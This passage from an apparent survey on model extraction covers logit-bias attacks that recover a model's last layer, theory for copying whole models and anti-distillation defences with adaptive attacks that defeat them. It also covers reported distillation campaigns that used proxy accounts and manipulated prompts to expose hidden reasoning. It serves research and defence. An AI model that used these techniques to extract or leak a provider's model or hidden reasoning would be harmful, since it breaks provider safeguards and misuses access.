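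How serious the 2024 attack is depends on the standard. In *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini said that an attack on a cipher counts if it reveals anything at all about the key, even with a tiny advantage, whereas he wants to recover all of a model's parameters. The 2024 attack was a clear break by the cipher standard, but it was not stealing as the MIT lecture defines it, because it did not give the attacker a working surrogate.

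### What Google and OpenAI changed

According to the Carlini team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial interfaces. They built a proof of concept in November and notified the affected companies in December. After a 90-day disclosure period, Google restricted queries that combine logit bias with logprobs, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

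The restriction makes the attack more expensive but does not stop it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until that token wins. The bias needed equals the difference between the two logits, and a binary search finds it. By adjusting many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues reduced the attack to 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when logprobs were available. If cost rose in proportion, the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost roughly $30,000 instead of $2,000, which would deter some attackers but not a competitor who had a use for the layer.

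Finlayson and colleagues found a shortcut that weakens the restriction further. After collecting d independent lists of logits, an attacker needs only d logits for a new prompt to calculate all the others. In the toy model, an attacker who learns that "the" scores 2 and "cat" scores 5 can calculate that "dog", "sat" and "ran" score 7, 9 and −3. The first attacker can also publish the d lists so that nobody else has to pay to collect them.

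Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped both attacks, but customers use it to block unwanted tokens and to control the form of an answer. Carlini and colleagues suggested a compromise in which customers could ban tokens but not adjust them by degrees. They also considered these options:

- **Noise:** the provider adds random errors to the logits, which may make the model less useful.
- **Rate limits:** the provider caps the number of biased queries for each prompt. This would require a shared record of all customers' queries, since an attacker could open several accounts.
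- **False width:** the provider adds random dimensions to the last layer that barely affect the output. This made GPT-2 Small, with its 768 dimensions, look like a model with 1,024.

Honest customers lost the easy way to read the probability of a token outside the top few, and outside auditors lost a way to check which model a service is running. The set of logit lists that a model can produce acts as a signature, and Finlayson and colleagues proposed using it to detect unannounced updates, or a company that passes off someone else's open model as its own. If the logits change but the signature stays the same, for example, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reconstructs this set through an interface to verify whose model a service is running. Because the leak allows such checks, Finlayson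 and colleagues preferred to call it a feature and advised against changing the interfaces.

### What interfaces exposed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's interface continued to expose enough information to recover the logits. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), it offered logit bias and the logprob of the most likely token, which a customer could use to find any other token's logprob by binary search. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) reported that two of OpenAI's interfaces still allowed this.

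Logit bias was still widely available in 2026. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, cite documentation for it from major hosted interfaces and inference software. They also give a new reason to keep it. Their method learns one fixed set of biases from a model's past answers and applies it to every token the model writes. This improved open models on mathematics and reasoning tests without access to their weights. Because the method reads probabilities from unbiased answers and adds the biases later, it would still work if providers banned combining probabilities with logit bias, but not if they removed logit bias altogether.

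In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that logit bias can also reveal the constant that softmax ignores, which earlier attacks had not recovered. Their attack needs only the identity of the chosen token. The leak comes from rounding, because computers store numbers just above 32 at half the precision of those just below it. Two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as two with 29.875 and 27.875. If the attacker raises both logits in a pair to about 32 and adds a tiny extra amount to one, rounding erases the extra amount for the first pair and preserves it for the second, so a different token can be chosen.

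With this method and the earlier ones, Chen and Gong recovered the complete last layer of a small open model, a 512 × 64 matrix, up to a change of basis. They tested the rounding leak on open models in three widely used serving programs and did not attack a commercial service. The extra constant is of little use to an attacker, since a copy of the model without it gives the same probabilities. A provider can hide the constant by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias, but this still exposes the differences between the logits.

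Attackers have made less progress towards removing the change of basis. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. Someone who knew the exact ellipse would know how the layer stretches and shifts its inputs. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. With the best method they know, fitting the ellipse takes time proportional to the sixth power of the hidden size, so it would take about 69 billion times as long for a hidden size of 4,096. They propose using the ellipse as a secret key for verifying a model's outputs, but say that they cannot rule out a faster way to recover it.

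Rounding may give attackers another way to recover the exact layer. Companies often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues note that few of the infinitely many candidates WG would fit such a coarse grid, perhaps only the true one. Finding a candidate that fits is NP-hard in general, and cryptographers base encryption schemes on similar problems. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, as did the early hardness proof for neural networks, and nobody has shown that the layers of real models are hard cases.

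### From one layer to the whole model

The low rank described so far applies only to the next token. Theorists have asked whether whole texts have a similar structure. If they do, an attacker could copy the model's behaviour and not just its last layer.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, represent a language model as a table with a column for every possible opening of a text and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation given that opening. If the table has rank S, then S numbers summarise everything about an opening that affects what comes next. Liu and Moitra prove that an attacker can learn any such model by choosing openings and receiving continuations sampled from the model. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with S, vocabulary size, text length and 1/η, where η is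 the permitted error. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within η of the original in total variation distance, which means the two models' probabilities for any set of texts differ by at most η.

This attacker needs only text, but the model must meet a strict condition. Hidden Markov models meet it, but these early language models, which move at random between a fixed number of internal states, are too simple to write meaningful prose.

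Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that filling the table with logits instead of probabilities matched modern models better. They measured parts of this table for several open models, using up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations. A low-rank matrix approximated each part well, and this pattern held as the parts grew, but it did not appear in an untrained model.

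Suppose that, in the toy example, C = 2A − B still holds whatever words are added to the end of all three prompts. An attacker could then generate the model's continuation of C by querying only A and B. Golowich and colleagues did this with OLMo-1b, an open model, and produced recognisable continuations of a prompt from the model's answers to scrambled, nonsensical prompts. They suggest that the technique might get past filters that inspect prompts. However, they also had to query the target prompt to find the right combination. They expect that an attacker could use a different model for that step, but did not test this.

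They also prove that if the logit table has rank exactly d, an attacker who can ask for the logits after any chosen text can learn the model to within ε, with queries and computing time polynomial in d, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/ε. If the noisy parity problem from the first section is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn every low-rank model from sample texts alone, because models with a logit table of rank two can already encode that problem.

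Real models have low rank only approximately. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, extend the result to them with an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker picks a set of basis openings and a list of test continuations, and queries the logits for each pair.
2. To predict the next token of a new text, the attacker finds a combination of basis openings that agrees with the text on the test continuations. A limit on the size of the coefficients keeps errors from multiplying as the text gets longer.
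3. The attacker checks these predictions against the victim on fresh continuations. If one fails, the attacker adds that continuation to the list and starts again.

Each failure reveals a direction missing from the list. A table of rank d has only d independent directions, so the failures stop after roughly d additions for each position in the text.

The proof requires the average approximation error to fall quickly as the rank d increases, to at most 1/dᶜ for some large constant c. For OLMo2-1b, an open model with about one billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues measured an error that shrank like 1/d⁰·¹. At that rate, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the rank, so the theorem does not cover this model. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. It produced readable sentences, though not all of them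 made sense (in one, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper").

All three theorems give conditions under which copying is guaranteed to succeed, but a model that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable. Withholding logits is not a complete defence either, because the algorithm for approximately low-rank models tolerates small errors in the logits, and an attacker with access to logit bias can reconstruct them closely enough to attempt the attack.

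## Outputs designed to spoil a copy's training

A chatbot provider can hide its logits, but an attacker can still use the text customers receive for distillation, in which a student model learns from the victim, or teacher. Reasoning traces are the most useful text for this purpose because they show the student how to break a problem into steps. Several groups have therefore tried to produce traces that are still useful to readers but make poor training data.

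Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the aim as two inequalities:

- accuracy of a student of the undefended teacher − accuracy of a student of the defended teacher > δ
- accuracy of the undefended teacher − accuracy of the defended teacher ≤ ε

Here δ is large and ε is small. An experiment can check the first inequality for one student trained in one way, but a guarantee would have to cover every student and training method.

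### Nasty teachers

The idea began with image classifiers. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher", a classifier that its owner trains to perform nearly as well as a normal one while misleading student models that learn from its scores. Scores normally help a student because they show which classes resemble each other, such as that a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. A teacher can rank "cat" first and still give misleading scores to the other classes. The effect is similar to that of the score perturbations described earlier, but it is trained into the model instead of being applied to each answer.

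The nasty teacher significantly degraded students trained by standard distillation, as well as students trained without access to the original data. A year later, *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) bypassed the defence with two methods designed for it, which increased learning from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63% on standard datasets. An attacker could also train on the top labels alone, as they could against the score perturbations.

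### Antidistillation sampling

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, and often several tokens would be suitable. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) use this freedom to favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on the output. As in Prediction Poisoning, the provider makes its calculations on a proxy student, a model that stands in for the attacker's.

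A candidate token x is harmful if one small training step on it would raise the proxy's loss ℓ on a set of test problems. Checking every token in the vocabulary this way would be far too slow. But for a small step, the change in loss is proportional to the inner product of the gradients of ℓ and log p(x), which is the same in either order. So the provider can instead calculate how the token's probability would change if the proxy took a small step that raised ℓ.

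The provider computes the loss gradient g once and saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights θ moved slightly along g, which makes it a little worse at the test problems. For each token it then compares the two copies:

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

Δ is positive for tokens that the worsened proxy favours. The teacher picks its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x))

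where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the usual temperature setting and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 60% and "but" 40%, with τ = 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "but". The probability of "but" rises to 64%.

The teacher in the tests was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different developer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the defence could lower the student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher still got 70% right. Raising the temperature enough to make the student do equally badly cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

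For customers, 70% accuracy is a heavy loss compared with the 87% that Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured in *The Distillation Game* for the same teacher without a defence. The defence also damages the traces more than the accuracy suggests. In one example from the 70% setting, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", apologises that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, and then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) accordingly argues that tests of such defences must measure how fluent and usable the reasoning is, as well as whether the answer is right.

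### DOGe: retraining the last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher by retraining its last layer, so it adds no work when the model answers. In effect, the training minimises

usual loss − λ · (average KL divergence between the teacher and the proxy students)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second pushes the teacher's reasoning, but not its final answer, away from what smaller models would predict.

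The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher. ARC tests science questions and CSQA common sense.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Student, Llama-3.2-1B | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Student, Gemma-3-1B | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the students lost between 8.4 and 23.1 points. The baseline for these losses is unclear, because the paper describes the comparison students in one place as distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as the original models with no distillation. If the second description is correct, the figures show that training on the defended text is worse than not training, but not how much the students would have gained from an undefended teacher.

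The defence also has a narrow working range. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.00003. At a third of that value the protection was modest, and at about three times it the performance of both teacher and student fell to almost zero. At the default setting, a typical trace is coherent but full of hesitation and redundant checks. In rarer cases the reasoning is meaningless and mixes languages.

Li and colleagues also state a theorem that students of the defended teacher do significantly worse. The theorem assumes that text the proxies find hard to learn is also hard for untested students, but this assumption is most of what they would need to prove to give a guarantee. They support it with experiments, including one in which a second proxy changed the results by less than one point. But that proxy came from the same model family as the first, and the experiment used only one student.

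### Trace rewriting

Ma and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and have another language model rewrite its traces. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, they have a language model propose candidates. They then train proxy students on the rewritten traces and feed the results into the next round of proposals. They also tried altering tokens directly with gradients, but this worked less well.

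The teacher was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better model to correct that model's mistakes, so it could not count on the same gain.

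Allouah and colleagues found that the rewritten GSM8K traces the team had published had a median length of two words, down from 240, and that 72% had at most five words. The defence had mostly deleted the reasoning, which checking only final answers would not reveal. Llama-3.2-3B scored 8.6% after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 57.7% after training on the originals. When Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on questions and answers alone, it scored 3.4%. The training set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that a provider could get much the same protection by withholding the trace.

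Short traces may also explain why the defence survived two adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues paraphrased the traces with a program called Parrot, and separately used a training method that gives more weight to informative steps. Both attacks made the student worse. If those traces were as short as the published ones, they left little to paraphrase or reweight.

### Students that clean, retry and select

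Most of these tests assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on every answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GSM8K test of antidistillation sampling with the original models and a slightly less passive attacker. It used 5,231 problems and five strengths of the defence, each of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

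The attacker's simplest step was to delete repetitive passages from the traces before training. This requires no extra queries or knowledge of the defence, yet it lifted the student above its undistilled accuracy at all five defence strengths. Next, the attacker repeated questions that the teacher had got wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost fully at the three mildest strengths. This step requires the right answers, which GSM8K includes but many real prompts would not.

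The last step was to make the teacher begin every response with the word "First". Some interfaces let customers write the opening of a response, though Anthropic removed the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Starting with "First" made the rest of the trace much less noisy and added about five points to the student's accuracy. With enough queries, the student then came close to full recovery at every strength of the defence.

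Libon and colleagues also argue more generally that a customer who needs correct answers from a defended model has to ask some questions more than once, and that a provider that allows this must allow it to attackers too. They therefore gave the attacker only as many queries as such a customer would need. At the defence's stronger settings, where customers need the most retries, that was enough for nearly full recovery.

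Allouah and colleagues studied an attacker who gives some traces more weight in training, without sending extra queries or editing the traces. The weight is proportional to exp(ηv), where v estimates how much a training step on the trace would reduce the student's loss on a separate set of problems. They used η = 0.5, so increasing a trace's v by 2 multiplies its weight by 2.7.

They also tested their own Product-of-Experts defence, which needs less computation. For each token, it raises the teacher's probability to the power 1 − γ and the proxy's to the power γ, then multiplies the two. This steers the teacher towards text that a small model might have written. In the table, "passive" students weight all traces equally and "adaptive" students use the weights above.

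| Problems and defence | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

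On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. In a separate run, discarding visibly broken traces raised the passive student's accuracy by only 2.6 points, leaving it 15.7 points below the adaptive student.

The weighting rule comes from a theorem by Allouah and colleagues, who treat distillation as a game. The teacher may depart from its normal text only by a set amount of KL divergence, and the student may depart from the released text only by another set amount. For any fixed measure of value v, they prove that the student's best weights are proportional to exp(ηv), and that the teacher's best reply to a fixed student is to multiply the probability of each output by exp(−λv). Antidistillation sampling approximates that reply. Allouah and colleagues also prove that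 the full game has an optimal pair of strategies.

These proofs set no limit on the student's final accuracy, so they do not guarantee that a model is protected. They concern only the average value v of the training text, and v is itself an estimate based on a single training step. The student in the game may only reweight what it has received, whereas a real attacker can also clean traces and retry, so the measured recovery is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve.

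A provider might try to make the damage harder to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) includes detectability in the defender's objective and alters only a few influential parts of a trace, so the rest stays coherent. That should help against an attacker who deletes gibberish, but an attacker who scores traces by their effect on a student model does not need to recognise the alteration.

### Why a stand-in student gives no assurance

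Antidistillation sampling classifies a token x as harmful if the proxy's gradients of the loss and of log p(x) have a positive inner product. The attacker's student has different gradients, so the same token may help it. In a toy example, both models have two weights and the gradient of log p(x) is (1, 1) for both. If the gradient of the loss is (2, −1) for the proxy, the inner product is 1 and learning the token raises the loss. If it is (1, −2) for the attacker's student, the inner product is −1 and learning the token lowers the loss. Even for the proxy, the calculation describes only a first small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

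In practice, students often have similar weaknesses. A defence tuned on a Qwen proxy also harmed a Llama student, which is evidence of transfer between architectures. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) provides later but narrower evidence. It tuned "undistillable" versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B against small Gemma and Qwen models, then tested them on larger students from the same two families. The undistillable versions' own test scores were almost unchanged or higher.

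The defence may also need recalibrating when the proxy changes. When Allouah and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-3B with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the same λ cut the teacher's accuracy from 82% to 21%. After they retuned λ, the teacher's accuracy returned to 82%, and the adaptive student again reached 52%. An attacker can also try several students and keep the best, so a defence has to work on the student it harms least.

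Paraphrasing has given mixed results. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the traces, and paraphrasing them with a program called DIPPER did not undo the damage on GSM8K. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests paraphrasing as a defence, on the theory that it keeps the student from learning the teacher's exact patterns. Whether the attacker or the defender does it, paraphrasing can remove useful information along with the poison. But a failed paraphrase shows only the limits of one program with one set of instructions. The failed 48-hour attack on networks with similar neurons was limited evidence in the same way.

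An attacker can also train the student with reinforcement learning after distillation. The student writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones, so it can unlearn habits that lead to wrong answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with three strengths of antidistillation sampling and concluded that the defence breaks easily. This attack needs problems with checkable answers, which researchers have also mostly used to test these defences.

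### Ten defences and six attacks

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests such defences against different attacks. It divides extraction into four stages: the attacker collects queries, the victim answers them, the attacker trains a surrogate, and someone evaluates the result. The six attacks differ in how they collect queries and train the surrogate. The table gives their results when copying Llama-3.3-70B into Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 queries and no defence. Accuracy is an average over six tasks, and fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's text resembles the victim's, with 1 for a perfect match.

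| Attack | How it trains the surrogate | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Imitates the victim's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Keeps only the parsed answer text | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Imitates answers to templates and follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Compares the victim's answers with the surrogate's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| SODA | Learns to prefer the victim's answers to the surrogate's | 61.1% | 0.338 |
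| GAD | Tries to fool a model that tells the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

SeqKD reached 60.7% accuracy with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000. The surrogate was already a capable chat model, and Liu and colleagues do not report its accuracy before extraction, so the reported accuracies may be a poor measure of what the attacks transferred.

They tested the defences on a different pair, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. For the three methods that spoil training data, the changes in the surrogate's accuracy, in percentage points, were small:

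| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only trace rewriting lowered accuracy under all three attacks, by less than one point each time. Antidistillation sampling had a clear effect on QEDKS but slightly helped SODA. These results do not refute the much larger effects in the original papers, which trained students on mathematical reasoning. Here, 80% of the queries came from general chat, and the accuracy test compared the probabilities of possible answers instead of having the surrogate write out a solution. Without any defence, the SeqKD surrogate's fidelity was already about zero (−0.019), so there was little imitation to prevent.

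The other seven defences did not hold across attacks either:

- **Query detectors.** Two detectors, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, but only 0% and 5% of SeqKD batches. PRADA flagged 0% and 5% of the two attacks' batches, and one of the four honest batches.
- **Hidden signals.** Three methods (ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity) plant signals in the text. ADFP left no signal in two of the three surrogates. For QEDKS, Radioactivity's test gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 whether or not the training text was marked, so it would have accused a surrogate that had never seen the signal.
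- **Lineage test.** DuFFin checks whether a suspect model answers a set of questions as the victim does. It ranked copies above unrelated models only 17% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The highest score went to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller chat model from the victim's own developer.

Liu and colleagues ran their paraphrasing and translation attacks only against the hidden signals, so their benchmark does not show whether the same rewriting would protect a student from antidistillation sampling, DOGe or trace rewriting. With Radioactivity, paraphrasing reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 58% to 56% and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173. Translation reduced them to 49% and 0.088. The defence tests also omit LoRD, GAD and Model Leeching, and they do not measure how much worse the victim's answers to its customers become in exchange for the few points of protection.

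## Distillation campaigns against commercial chatbots, 2024 to 2026

The attacks benchmarked by Liu and colleagues copied models with at most 10,000 queries. American AI companies and the US government say that Chinese developers have used millions of queries since 2024 to copy commercial chatbots. Almost everything the public knows about these campaigns comes from the accusers, who have released little of their evidence.

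Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute concerns distillation without permission, usually in breach of the provider's terms of use. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many answers the attacker can obtain and partly on how much computing power is available for training. A provider can therefore benefit from limiting the answers attackers can obtain, even if it cannot stop every attacker.

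### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026, Google reported a campaign that had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI told Congress in a memo that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

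| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and policy.

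The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. The individual prompts looked ordinary too. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A detector that examines each client separately, as PRADA does, would not detect this pattern.

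Anthropic connected the accounts using information from outside the prompts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and IP addresses. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's public product plans. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, partly because other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

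Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A defence that takes weeks to tune for each new model would miss much of the data collection.

AI CERTs, a certification company, reported that the three companies had not commented publicly and that no independent forensic report had verified Anthropic's evidence. It also noted that heavy but legitimate benchmarking could resemble some of the patterns Anthropic treats as suspicious.

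It is unclear how much the law could help the providers. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law if the attacks are as the companies describe them. It also objects to treating every breach of a provider's terms as theft. It considers the use of false identities more serious legally, because this could support a civil or criminal claim.

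### The joint advisory of September 2026

The White House took up the accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

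The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

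Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but even then the two American models came out after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot would not have needed covert access to because OpenAI lets anyone download its weights. These problems do not disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about which model trained which.

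Among other measures, the agencies recommend that American companies improve detection, including by checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large business. They also recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers share information, since a campaign that spreads its requests over all of them may look small to each.

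The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Adaptive Misinformation and antidistillation sampling use the same idea, and both did worse against adaptive attackers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A company that follows this advice should therefore expect adaptive attackers. It would also give worse answers, without warning, to any customer it wrongly suspected.

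### Hidden reasoning and the July campaign

Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, so providers hide them. OpenAI shows customers only a summary. A developer's program may also receive the full trace in encrypted form and send it back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured the effect of hiding the trace by training student models on full traces and on summaries. Anthropic used traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. 许 reports scores of 80.4% with full traces and 71.8% with summaries in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

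OpenAI's experiment used a teacher at the level of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. The teacher worked on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy of a student model learned from the teacher's full traces and another from summaries, and both then went through a short period of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the results below for two tests of cybersecurity skill. The budget is the amount of reasoning the student could do on each problem, in weighted tokens.

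| Test | Budget | Reinforcement learning | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | before | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | about 16,000 | after | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full traces were clearly better at the largest budget, but on ExploitBench summaries were better at the small one. The student that saw only summaries improved from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro during reinforcement learning, so hiding the full trace did not prevent the copy from becoming fairly capable. OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training methods.

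*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* is more pessimistic, reporting that simple attacks on existing commercial models, using data that customers can easily obtain, improved a student's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces. It concludes that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough for an attacker to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. OpenAI's results after reinforcement learning do not show this equality at the largest budget. The difference may be due to the models, the tasks or the amount of further training, which OpenAI kept light.

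Attackers have also obtained models' hidden reasoning. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation in which attackers manipulated interactions with its models to make protected reasoning visible to themselves. The attackers did not break the encryption or enter a database.

Encryption offers the kind of formal guarantee that model owners lack, but it protects the reasoning trace only from someone who has the encrypted text but not the key. The model must be able to read the trace to use it, and the guarantee does not limit what the model then writes.

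Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI traced the campaign's first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully stopped the operation. OpenAI's figures do not show how many of the prompts succeeded.

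On those two days, the average user sent four suspicious prompts, far too few for PRADA to run its test. OpenAI needed to recognise the prompts or find links between the accounts.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but was unsure whether all the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution, citing security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply. Outside researchers had reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI said other companies' models had it too. OpenAI shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum.

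### New defences in autumn 2026

Anthropic published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* on 12 October 2026, and OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. The two companies now use similar defences.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tie hidden reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it. If a developer's program changes an earlier part of a GPT-6.2 conversation, OpenAI discards the reasoning that came after the change. For some of its latest models, Anthropic prevents newer developer accounts from editing the conversation history.

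Both also use classifiers, separate models meant to detect attempts to extract reasoning. OpenAI checks incoming requests and outgoing text, including the instructions the model sends to other software. It also trains the model to refuse requests to extract its reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation.

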